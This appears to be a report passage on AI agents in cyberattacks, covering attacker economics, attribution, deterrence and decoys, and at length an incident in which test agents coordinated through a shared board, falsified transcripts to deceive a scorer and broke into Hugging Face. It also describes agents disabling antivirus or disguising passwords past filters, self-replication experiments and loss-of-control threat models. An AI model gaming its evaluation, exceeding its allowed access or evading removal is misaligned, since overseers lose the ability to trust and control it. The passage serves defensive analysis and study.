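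Attackers now trade in access to other people's models. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three linked actors who found, tested and sold such access. Decoys recorded 35,000 of their attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 external requests, though some may not have been attacks.

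Herley argues that an attacker's costs are never quite zero. Even stolen access has a cost, because an attacker who uses it gives up the chance to sell it. It also tends to be short-lived. One network of hijacked machines made millions of requests with leaked keys, but the keys stopped working after about 24 hours. An agent that depends on stolen keys for a month-long campaign would have to keep finding new ones.

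### Turning access into money

Herley thinks turning access into money is harder than it looks. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers, so recruiting mules is the bottleneck. Herley also cites a market where criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers, or at most 18 cents each. That price is old, but it suggests that spending $50 to break into a home computer would usually lose money.

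A recent case supports him. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man with almost no hacking ability who gave coding agents lists of addresses and vague, misspelled instructions. The agents got him into at least 14 companies and ranked the victims by how much ransom each might pay. One machine was attached to a bitcoin wallet worth roughly $4 million, but the wallet's key file was encrypted. OALABS, the research group that obtained his files, found no evidence that he made any money.

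The security company Gambit traced a more successful campaign, in which an operator used Cairn and two other frameworks to steal more than 600,000 unexpired card records from at least 27 companies. Card records have an established market, so the thief did not need to negotiate with each victim. Extortion takes more work. If checking the agent's claims, valuing the data and negotiating took ten hours per victim, 100 break-ins would take an operator 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Agents can do some of this work, and one helped to set the ransoms in the extortion campaign of August 2025. But an agent can invent a customer database just as it can invent a password, and victims will not pay to stop the publication of data that doesn't exist.

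In a talk on the same theme, Herley points out that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for all of them. The server that held exploit_agent also contained scripts for removing other attackers' backdoors. This competition does little to help victims, who may be compromised by more than one attacker.

### Agents on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same cheap agents as attackers. Fagerland, quoted in Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, advises companies to run agents that do what the attackers' agents do and automatically test everything the companies have on the internet. At $5 a test, a hospital with 20 internet-facing systems could test each of them every month for about $1,200 a year.

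Fixing security flaws takes more work than testing for them. At a hospital, someone has to check the findings, arrange for a supplier to update the laboratory system and find an hour when the wards can do without it. An attacker's agent needs only one flaw it can exploit, while the hospital's agent may report forty to an IT department of three people. Large companies can more easily turn automated testing into better security because they already employ people to act on the results.

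### Who loses the most protection

Banks and defence ministries have always been worth a skilled attacker's time and have built their defences accordingly. Most home users are still worth less than an attempt costs. Agents change the risk most for organisations in between, such as clinics, schools, charities and small manufacturers. By the figures above, a victim used to be safe from careful financial attackers if a break-in would earn the attackers less than a threshold somewhere between $1,400 and $17,000. With agents, that threshold could be nearer $50 or $100, plus the cost of turning access into money. Espionage changes in a similar way. Help Net Security reports that the framework logged access to more than one million member records at an American teachers' union, one of the Cairn spies' victims.

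These organisations also gain the most from an extra defence. In Lohn's model, a sixth defence cuts the hospital's chance of a breach in 100 campaigns from 54 to 25 per cent, while a sixteenth cuts a bank's from about 0.004 to 0.002 per cent. The hospital can often start with something inexpensive. Unit 42 found that the spies on Cairn mostly used weak passwords, faulty login checks and old published flaws. The agents had raised the volume of attacks but not their complexity. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* notes that settings that required a login were enough to stop the Hermes agent. Software makers could make such settings the default, which would protect customers with no security staff.

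One argument for funding a hospital's security improvements from outside its own budget is that a weakly defended organisation can put others at risk. Intruders use its cloud account and model access to attack the next victim, and the organisation is billed for the model usage. When skilled attackers were scarce, hardening one hospital might have sent the attacker to the hospital in the next town. An operator who spends $4 on each attempt will probably try both anyway, so hardening one is less likely to divert an attack to the other.

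## The assumption that a person stands behind the attack

The hospital's insurance includes a negotiator, who is useful only if someone answers the messages. Other parts of security planning also assume that a person is behind the attack. Analysts identify attackers by their habits, so that victims know what a familiar group is likely to do next. Governments threaten attackers with prison to deter them. Police and technology companies end campaigns by arresting the operator or cutting off command and control.

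Defenders can identify an attacker only if attackers have different habits and those habits leave traces. Deterrence works only if a person decides whether to attack, cares about punishment and thinks it likely. An arrest ends a campaign only if the campaign can't continue without its operator, and cutting command and control works only if the intruder's software can't carry on without that channel. An agent can undermine one of these conditions and leave the others intact. For example, an operator whom nobody can identify may still have to approve every break-in.

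### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes a method for working from the traces of an attack towards the attacker. Analysts divide an intrusion into events and record four things about each, drawn as the corners of a diamond: the adversary, the capability (its tools and techniques), the infrastructure (such as servers and internet addresses) and the victim. The model's first axiom is that every event has an adversary taking a step towards an intended goal.

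The adversary corner is usually empty at first, and analysts try to fill it by "pivoting" from a known corner to a neighbouring one. Suppose the hospital finds malware on a billing computer. The malware contacts a web domain, whose records lead to a second domain. That second domain appeared in an earlier attack on a clinic, and the investigators of that attack identified the group behind it. Analysts also cluster events that share features into activity groups, and they work out an attacker's daily routine from the times of events.

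The model separates the adversary operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the adversary customer, who benefits from it. In the Cairn campaigns, software did most of what an adversary operator does, and the person who typed the goal was closer to a customer. An analyst can avoid this problem by recording the agent as a capability, but that capability reveals less about the adversary. A tool that a group built for itself is evidence of that group's involvement, whereas anyone who has downloaded Cairn could have used it. Clustering attacks by tool would group the suspected Chinese spies who used Cairn with the thief who used it to steal card records. The daily timing of activity is also less informative because agents work at night, although the messages a person types still show when that person is awake.

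Bollinger and colleagues instead treat the AI system itself as the adversary. They believe this is the first formal use of such a framework for a non-human attacker. This approach makes sense for a system outside human control, but in a delegated campaign it would leave out the person who wanted the attack. They have not validated their framework on real incidents.

Analysts compare attacks with catalogues that have a related gap. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to categories in MITRE ATT&CK, but found that the catalogue has no identifiers for an agent running a whole attack or changing course without human intervention. Those behaviours distinguished the most dangerous attackers in its data.

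The more common a habit is in one group's attacks than in others, the more it helps identify that group. Suppose an analyst finds four independent habits, each three times as common in the suspected group's attacks as in others. Together they multiply the odds that the group is responsible by 3⁴, or 81. If other attackers' agents pick up the same habits until each is only 1.2 times as common in the group's attacks, the four together roughly double the odds.

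### Five imitated groups in twenty runs

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can copy such habits. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the public ATT&CK pages of five groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China and Lazarus from North Korea. Each imitation attacked two simulated networks, a company with about 20 machines and a military exercise with about 15 machines in two organisations. An AI defender, either Opus 4.6 or the smaller alias2-mini, had a 30-minute head start to secure the network. They ran every combination once, for a total of 20 runs, each with about five and a half hours of attack.

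The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in every company run. In the military exercise, they took over no machines in nine runs and two machines in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended. The researchers attribute this to how the military network was divided, which limited the attackers regardless of which group the agent was imitating.

In all 20 runs, the agents began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. Differences between the imitated groups appeared only later. In eight of the ten company runs, the agents took over Velociraptor, the defenders' own tool for managing machines, and used it for command and control, which none of the five profiles describes. In the company runs, the share of observed techniques that appear in the imitated group's official profile ranged from 55 per cent for Lazarus to 80 per cent for APT29.

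Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now act like state-backed groups, and that anyone with access to a model could easily frame another country. Their results support a narrower claim. The percentages compare each imitation only with the profile of the group it imitated. Profiles overlap, so the APT29 imitation might have matched APT28's profile nearly as well. The agents also used only 4 to 34 per cent of the techniques that each profile contained and the networks allowed, and the paper describes the imitation as too generic. Generic behaviour helps an attacker remain anonymous but doesn't point investigators to somebody else.

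None of the imitations used custom malware or encrypted command and control, gained entry through targeted phishing emails, or removed its traces. Analysts recognise these groups partly by such behaviour. The experiment also didn't include analysts trying to name the group from the evidence, which would have been the most direct test.

The study used one attacking model and mainly one scaffold, so the shared opening may be a habit of that model. A preliminary test with another scaffold has reproduced distinctive behaviour for two of the five groups. The Velociraptor takeovers depended on login details that the simulated network's designers had left in place. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes both the scaffold and alias2-mini. It is still plausible that different attackers look alike early on, since they would be using the same model and tools, and that is when a hospital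 most needs to know who is attacking it.

### What operators reveal about themselves

In several real cases from 2026, investigators learned a good deal about the operators from the instructions they gave their agents, rather than from the attack techniques. An operator has to instruct an agent in ordinary language, and those instructions can reveal the writer's native language, skill and interests. The Cairn operators wrote in Chinese, the amateur who got into 14 companies misspelled his instructions, and the operator in Operation Snowball named three machines to leave alone. Cisco Talos describes attackers who wrote standing permissions into their agents' memory and instruction files, which gives investigators more of the operator's own words.

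A hospital that examines only its own computers will find none of this evidence, which is mostly on the attacker's server or with the company that runs the model. Even if investigators obtain it, identifying the operator's language only narrows the search to millions of people. An operator could also disguise their language by having a model translate the instructions or add comments in Russian to every file. Investigators should therefore give less weight to a tidy comment in a program than to a hurried message sent after something went wrong. The choice of targets is harder to fake, because attacking the wrong organisations wastes the operator's time and money. Unit 42 relied on the choice of targets when it linked the Cairn espionage to China.

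### Whether punishment can still deter

A simple argument that agents make deterrence useless runs as follows:

1. An agent carries out the attack.
2. An agent does not fear punishment.
3. So the threat of punishment cannot prevent the attack.

The first two statements are true of an unattended Cairn run, but the third does not follow from them. The threat of prison cannot deter malware either. It is meant to deter the person who decides whether to start the attack, and every campaign described so far had such a person.

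The threat of punishment fails if the person behind the attack is unknown, absent or indifferent. Deterring an unknown operator depends on the operator's own estimate of the risk, so a criminal who wrongly feels safe is as hard to deter as one who is safe. An absent operator may have died or lost interest while the agent continues, and in some cases no operator chose the harmful objective. An indifferent operator might be an intelligence officer whose own government ordered the attack. The threat then has to reach that government, for instance through sanctions, and other states will want to be confident of who was responsible before they impose them.

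Some operators still seem to worry about punishment. The PaperCut attacker, probably a Russian speaker, excluded Russia from the target list, perhaps to avoid the police at home. The attacker who used Hermes took more care to stay hidden when attacking a government body by hand.

Agents could also weaken deterrence by making large campaigns easy. Suppose a break-in earns $900 and has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the operator, who would pay $200,000 to avoid the punishment. One break-in isn't worth the risk, because the expected punishment is $1,000. Over 100 break-ins, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, so the expected punishment is about $79,000, which is less than the $90,000 earned. The operator can be exposed only once, but the earnings keep growing, so someone deterred from one break-in may find a hundred worthwhile. Before agents, few people could carry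 out a hundred. Courts can partly offset this by giving longer sentences for larger campaigns.

A threat also has to deter the operator before they start the agent, because an operator who becomes frightened a week later can stop the agent only if it still accepts instructions.

### Cutting off an agent's inference

Arresting the operators of GTG-1002 would have ended the campaign, because their agents waited for approval before attacking. On Cairn, an arrest would have prevented new runs, but a run already under way might have continued for two more days without an operator. The agent would still have needed a model to make each further decision.

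Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the companies that run models the most reliable structural point for detecting AI systems outside human control. The most capable models run mostly on a small number of cloud services, and an agent that uses one of these models has to contact the service for every step of its reasoning. The Diamond Model would class these companies as service providers, like the internet companies and domain registrars that attackers depend on, often without the providers' knowledge.

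A model company can see much more than an internet provider because it receives the agent's record of the attack along with each request. It can also stop the agent everywhere at once by closing the account, whereas a hospital can only remove it from its own network. A single request may reveal little, though. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that GTG-1002 became visible as an attack only in the sequence of requests, which progressed from wider coverage of a target to confirmed weaknesses, deeper access, and then organised collection of data. Irregular suggests that companies limit session length and how much high-impact work one account can do, and slow, flag or freeze accounts whose use begins to look like a campaign.

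Attackers can respond by dividing the work among several companies. Suppose each company investigates any account that probes ten organisations. If an operator splits 30 targets evenly among four companies, each company sees only seven or eight, so none of them investigates. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a common standard for alerts about agents and an international exchange where model companies, cloud companies and others can combine what they see. The exchange would have to work quickly, because a warning that arrives after two days would be too late for most of the recorded Cairn runs.

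Stolen access is a further difficulty. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent that Symantec found used other people's models partly to keep its operators anonymous and avoid account bans. The company running the model then sees the victim's name, and closing the account cuts off the victim as well as the agent. Closing it still leaves the agent without model access until it finds another source.

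### Models on the attacker's own computers

All of this works poorly against an agent that uses an open-weight model on its operator's own hardware, because no model company receives its requests or can close its account. Bollinger and colleagues note that outsiders can see less as agents move from cloud services to a mix of cloud and local computing, and then to entirely local computing. They think the opportunity for detection may be closing.

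The disadvantage of using a local model depends on the target. A small open-weight model was enough for the Toronto worm, but small models have achieved nothing against some harder networks. An attacker might therefore run a local model for routine work and send the difficult steps to a stronger commercial one. The commercial provider would then see only a few requests, but they would be the most revealing, such as a request to analyse an unknown flaw.

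A local agent still needs a computer with an owner, an electricity supply and an internet connection. If the agent runs its model on captured machines inside the hospital, the hospital can stop the model from running. Few of the hospital's machines are likely to have a suitable processor, so the IT department can list those that do and investigate unexplained heavy use at night.

### Checks on computing power and payments

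Attackers without suitable hardware have to rent or steal it. Cloud companies usually check little more than a new customer's payment card or bank details, though they check businesses somewhat more. They could require proof of identity before renting out enough processors to run a capable model, and model companies could require it before giving access to their strongest models. Payment companies could open accounts only for registered agents, or require registration for payments above a set amount. Exchanges could apply the same rule when an agent converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Decentralised exchanges might ignore the rule, but the larger ones, where an agent could convert large sums, are more likely to comply.

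Identity checks would probably hinder an agent that has to support itself more than one with a human operator. A person can show a real identity document, borrow somebody else's or pay a front company. The campaigns on record are also cheap. NorForge estimates that the models for the attack on online shops cost roughly $240 a day, too little to stand out among a cloud company's customers. The checks could still help investigators after an attack by giving them a name to start from.

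When a cloud company finds a hostile agent, it can match its response to the evidence. If it sees only early signs, it might suspend a login or slow the processors, which would do little harm to an innocent customer. With strong evidence of a serious attack, it could cut the power, cooling or network connection by hand, since a capable agent might interfere with a digital off switch. But this could also disrupt other customers who may depend on the same data centre, such as a hospital.

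Police can sometimes act without the computer owner's help. The US Justice Department has used a search warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' computers, and a court might allow it to remove copies of an agent in the same way. For computers abroad, the department would need other governments' cooperation.

### Decoys for agents

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system with no legitimate use that defenders set up to attract intruders. Defenders don't need to know who is attacking, or whether a person is involved, to use one. Suppose the hospital adds 100 decoys to its 2,000 machines and an intruder tries 30 machines at random. The chance that it touches at least one decoy is 1 − (2,000/2,100)³⁰, or about 77 per cent. False alarms should be rare, because clerks have no reason to open a decoy. However, a careful intruder doesn't choose at random, so the decoys have to look like worthwhile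 targets.

Decoys can also help show whether an intruder is an agent. *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes a network of decoy servers with weak passwords, which the researchers made easy to find through search engines that hackers use. The servers contain planted instructions aimed at language models and measure how quickly a visitor responds. An ordinary script cannot follow these instructions, and a person who does will usually take longer than a model.

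Another kind of decoy, like the one that captured the Symantec agent's instructions, imitates an unprotected AI model. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a visitor in 2026 who listed the models on one of these decoy servers and then sent it a set of attack tools, but no target. Zenity Labs thinks the visitor was testing the server before relying on it. If enough of the unprotected models on the internet were decoys, attackers would have to check each one carefully or pay for their own inference.

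Inside a network, decoys can waste an agent's time. In experiments with Perry, a system for testing deception against attackers, autonomous agents spent about 90 per cent of their commands on decoys. Static decoys mostly delayed the agents, and stopping the agents required defences that reacted to their actions. Even a delay helps a hospital whose analyst needs half an hour to read an alert.

Planted instructions may stop working as models get better at ignoring them, and operators can filter what their agents read. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend public funding for research on decoys for agents, and they want organisations that already run decoys to start recording agent activity. They also propose that legitimate agents carry identifiers that critical services can verify. If the hospital's own agents and its suppliers' agents carried identifiers, the hospital could question or block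 any agent without one, even if it never found out who had sent the agent. Intruders could still steal identifiers, as they now steal passwords.

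## When no operator chose the objective

Arresting an operator or threatening one with prison works only if somebody wanted the attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Cases like this raise the possibility that an agent could become a threat actor in its own right and take the place that a criminal group or a spy service has in the hospital's threat model. The argument for this has four premises:

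1. An agent can hold a goal over a long period.
2. That goal can depart from what its operator wanted.
3. The agent can obtain what it needs to keep running.
4. It can survive attempts to remove it.

If only the second premise is true of an agent, it is a faulty product that its owner can switch off. But the four premises are related. A more capable model would probably be better at holding a goal, finding resources and avoiding removal, so three of them could become true at about the same time. If each premise had an even chance of being true, the probability that all four hold would therefore probably be higher than the 6 per cent or so expected if they were independent.

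Bollinger and colleagues warn that phrases such as "pursuing goals" can suggest human intentions that an AI system may not have. Here, an agent's "goal" means the outcome that best predicts what it will do next.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company turns off its production safeguards for such tests and runs the agents in an isolated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but most of the activity came from an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

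METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and some of their tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them began leaving messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board.

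To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into its target. Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, for example by falsifying their own transcripts. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR believes that OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the computed flags would have passed.

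The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, they found login details that the site's users had left exposed online. The next day, they got inside the company's systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They gained administrator-level access in several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command. OpenAI reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

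METR concludes that the agents' main motive was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had no answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined because they expected it to help the shared research and because they generally tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. One agent refused because it judged the attack malicious.

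The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. Around the start of 12 July, many of the runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator METR identified. The investigators do not know why. The break-in had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

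OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed on the questions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators spent six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified commands, though the ones METR noticed were small tests. The two reports agree on the main events, but both depend on OpenAI's records.

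### Whether it was a campaign

The agents' work from 8 to 13 July was a campaign as this report has used the term. They gained internet access, falsified transcripts, broke into Hugging Face and stored tools in other people's accounts, all to get a pass from the scorer.

The level of the objective is less clear. OpenAI had assigned each agent to exploit one program through one specified flaw. The agents behaved as if the assignment had been to get a passing score, which left the target and the method open. They then chose Hugging Face because it might hold something they needed. No agent in the criminal campaigns on record chose a victim for that reason.

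The agents also pass the vanished-operator test for those five days, because they kept choosing new operations with nobody directing them. Formally, they were acting on a strategic-level objective, though a very small one that nobody had set. It did not extend beyond the test they were taking, since an agent would have had nothing left to do once the scorer accepted its flag.

### Holding a goal

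Five days is a long time for an agent to pursue one aim, but a spy may stay in a network for months. The shared aim outlasted many of the agents that worked on it because their messages preserved it, much as an organisation's files do when staff leave. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its research to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer became the coordinator.

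But the board also depended on new agents, which OpenAI was unknowingly supplying. Further batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July, and activity dropped when many of the runs ended. The experiments on goal drift showed that agents can also lose track of a goal while they are still running. No published case shows an agent holding on for weeks to an aim that nobody gave it.

Developers are working to make agents more persistent, because an agent that gives up easily is of little use. According to OpenAI's report, persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers intended. There is also a theoretical argument that training on long tasks will encourage self-preservation, since an agent has to keep running to finish its work. The July agents provide little support for this, because some of them took part in experiments that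 they knew could end their runs.

### Departing from the operator's aim

This premise has the most evidence. The behaviour in the Hugging Face case began about two months before the July attack. In May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in the software store asking other agents to upload it. Later that month, agents used login details that Hugging Face users had exposed to create a repository on the site, although OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the attack. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

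The agents also affected outside organisations other than Hugging Face. In July they used a customer's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and took over a container (an isolated working environment) that another customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

Agents have acted without authorization in other tests too. In one, Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real flaws and escaped its test environment. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI considers other incidents involving the institute and Irregular separate from the July intrusion.

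Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, examined whether agents doing ordinary office work would attack their employer. The researchers built a network for a fictional company and ran three scenarios with commercially available models:

- A research agent could not open a restricted document on the company's internal website. The agent supervising it kept demanding results, and the research agent eventually found a flaw in the website's software and used it to read the document.
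- A user asked a backup agent to download a file that contained malware. When the antivirus program blocked the download, the agent found an administrator's password, turned the program off and tried again.
- A user asked two agents to publish a social media post that included a password. A filter blocked the post, and in some runs the agents disguised the password to get it through.

None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned hacking. Irregular thinks that four conditions contributed: freedom to run any command, instructions that stress urgency or initiative, error messages that draw attention to security, and agents that urge each other to continue.

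Only the first scenario had no malicious user, and its instructions were unusually forceful. They told the supervising agent not to accept a refusal and to have obstacles worked around creatively. In the other two scenarios, the agents usually refused or stopped when the security software blocked them. Irregular does not give success rates, so the study shows that such behaviour can happen but not how often a company should expect it. The study also cites a February 2026 case outside the laboratory, in which a coding agent trying to stop a web server met a login barrier and found another way to gain full administrator rights.

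A larger collection comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Bollinger and colleagues report that the centre found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as deceiving a user, in more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations. That is about 0.4 per cent, but the rate in ordinary use can't be inferred from it because people are more likely to share strange conversations. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026.

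In most of these cases, the agent broke a rule about how to do its work while still trying to deliver something its user had requested. Breaking such a rule can be enough to harm a third party, but these cases contain little evidence of an agent adopting an entirely new purpose.

### Copying itself to new machines

The July agents relied on OpenAI's computers for the inference behind every decision. An agent without an owner would need its own source of inference. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. This included copying the model's weights, the very large files of numbers that training produces.

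The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT run only on their developers' servers, so they copied a Qwen model instead. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model that carried out the attack | Success in runs where it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
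| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The published headline figures leave out refusals. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. In another test, the smaller Qwen model started on one machine in Canada and, without human help, copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

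A population of copies grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one other before somebody removes it. If an attempt takes an hour and succeeds with probability *p*, a copy has to survive for about 1/*p* hours to replace itself, which is three hours at 33 per cent and about 17 at 6 per cent. The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations was much longer, at 14 days, so the copies could spread quickly if they had enough suitable targets.

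Finding suitable targets is probably the hardest part. Air and colleagues told the agent where each target was, gave the target one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and left login details inside the application. Every target also had an expensive processor able to run the model. The researchers think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with such processors would be the main bottleneck on the real internet.

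They also distinguish between somebody deliberately releasing a self-copying agent and an agent copying itself on its own initiative. Their experiment directly supports only the first possibility, because they instructed the agents to make copies. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations even as success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have provoked similar behaviour by training Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied its own weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control group.

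An agent may not need to copy its weights. Bollinger and colleagues point out that it could pay for inference from commercial providers under a false name. It would need money, and a provider could close its account, but the agent could use a much stronger model than most captured machines can run.

### Surviving removal

OpenAI's attempts to stop its agents' misuse of the software store give mixed evidence. In late June, agents gained administrator rights to the store and created a permanent account for themselves. On 5 July the company took the store offline, and over two days it revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board in a different way. The earlier agents had not survived, so new runs were repeating the behaviour. The research model had been in training while the first board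 was open, so training may have reinforced the behaviour.

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in storage, and on 19 July they used them to regain administrator rights. Again, no agent had to stay hidden during the six days in between, because the files were still there. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

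OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Six days later it found and stopped one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding, but OpenAI had still overlooked a model running on its own computers. Defenders would find it much harder to track down copies scattered across other people's machines.

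So far, when agents have been removed, only their notes, accounts and methods have remained for others to use. There is no confirmed case of an agent outside a test resisting its owner's attempt to shut it down and continuing to run elsewhere.

### Routes to loss of control

Loss of control means that an agent's operators can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The HACCA report describes three ways this could happen to a highly capable attack agent.

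The first case is misalignment. For example, an agent that an army built to disrupt a military network might spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. The second is adversarial exploitation, in which an attacker takes over the agent, perhaps by capturing its command channel or planting false memories. The attacker then chooses the objective, so investigators who trace the agent to its operator would blame the wrong party. In the third, several agents each work as intended but interact in ways nobody planned. The report compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems set off a market crisis faster than people could respond.

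The July intrusion combined the first and third routes. Individual agents were already looking for ways to cheat, and the message board let hundreds of them combine their efforts into one attack. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. The HACCA report says lasting loss of control is unlikely with early systems of this kind, because an escaped agent would have to support itself and stay focused while many parties tried to shut it down.

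Bollinger and colleagues develop two threat models for AI systems outside human control. In one, the "power-seeking agent", an agent learns that its developer may modify it. It obtains extra computing power through plausible requests, copies its weights to outside servers, and buys more computing power with cryptocurrency. It preserves itself to pursue its original goal, and the harm is a side effect. According to the paper, current systems have not fully demonstrated the abilities this requires.

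The second model, "institutional compromise", requires no new abilities. An institution gives an agent wide powers, and the agent pursues its assigned measure of success too far. In the paper's example, a defence ministry's logistics agent reroutes supplies for six months and gives explanations that satisfy its supervisors. Everybody knows which system made the decisions, but nobody recognises the problem until troops run short during a conflict.

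At the hospital, this could be an agent that schedules operations and has been told to shorten the average wait. It might keep postponing the longest procedures, and the staff might stop checking its lists once the average improved. A threat model that covers only outsiders would leave this out, just as the British banks' threat model left out their own employees. Irregular recommends that organisations include their own agents among possible adversaries. For the hospital, that would mean limiting what the scheduling agent can change and having somebody review its decisions even when the results look good.

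When the paper appeared on 23 June 2026, its authors knew of no confirmed case that could test either model. The intrusion a few weeks later fits neither exactly. The agents left their test environment and gained access to outside systems, as in the first model, but they were trying to satisfy a measure of success, as in the second.

### Whether the agents had an aim of their own

A sceptic would say that these agents pursued their assigned tasks too literally, had no lasting aim of their own, and stopped when somebody switched them off. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. A reader responding to a Planned Obsolescence article suggests that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that communication and concealment helped it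 do so.

These agents pursued the score at the expense of the task, so "too literally" does not quite describe what they did. An agent that took its assignment literally would have kept to one program and one flaw, and reported failure if the task was impossible. Some agents also gave up their own chance of a score by volunteering for experiments that could end their runs but teach the others something. METR found that the recruiters for these experiments looked for agents with little budget left, and sometimes argued that an agent had already forfeited its score. The sacrifice was therefore often small, but an agent concerned only with its own task would have gained nothing by making it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) now describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

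The sceptic has a stronger case against a lasting aim. Wherever METR saw agents reason about falsifying their transcripts, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They also showed no apparent interest in altering the written reasoning in which they discussed the plan. Neither report gives evidence of a purpose that would have outlasted the evaluation. But METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine both questions.

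One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair if the warning is about the second premise. Hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and this required only a few days of persistence. The third and fourth premises are much weaker, and they matter most for whether an owner can end such an attack after discovering it.

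The agents stopped when OpenAI shut them down, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

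## What large-scale harm would require

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together without doing large-scale harm. An agent with a strategic-level objective could do more damage with the same number of break-ins by carrying them out as parts of one plan. It could choose targets whose failures make each other worse, gain access to them months in advance, attack them all on the same day, and attack again once they recover. No agent in the recorded campaigns has done this, so the example below is invented.

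### Six water utilities and two repair crews

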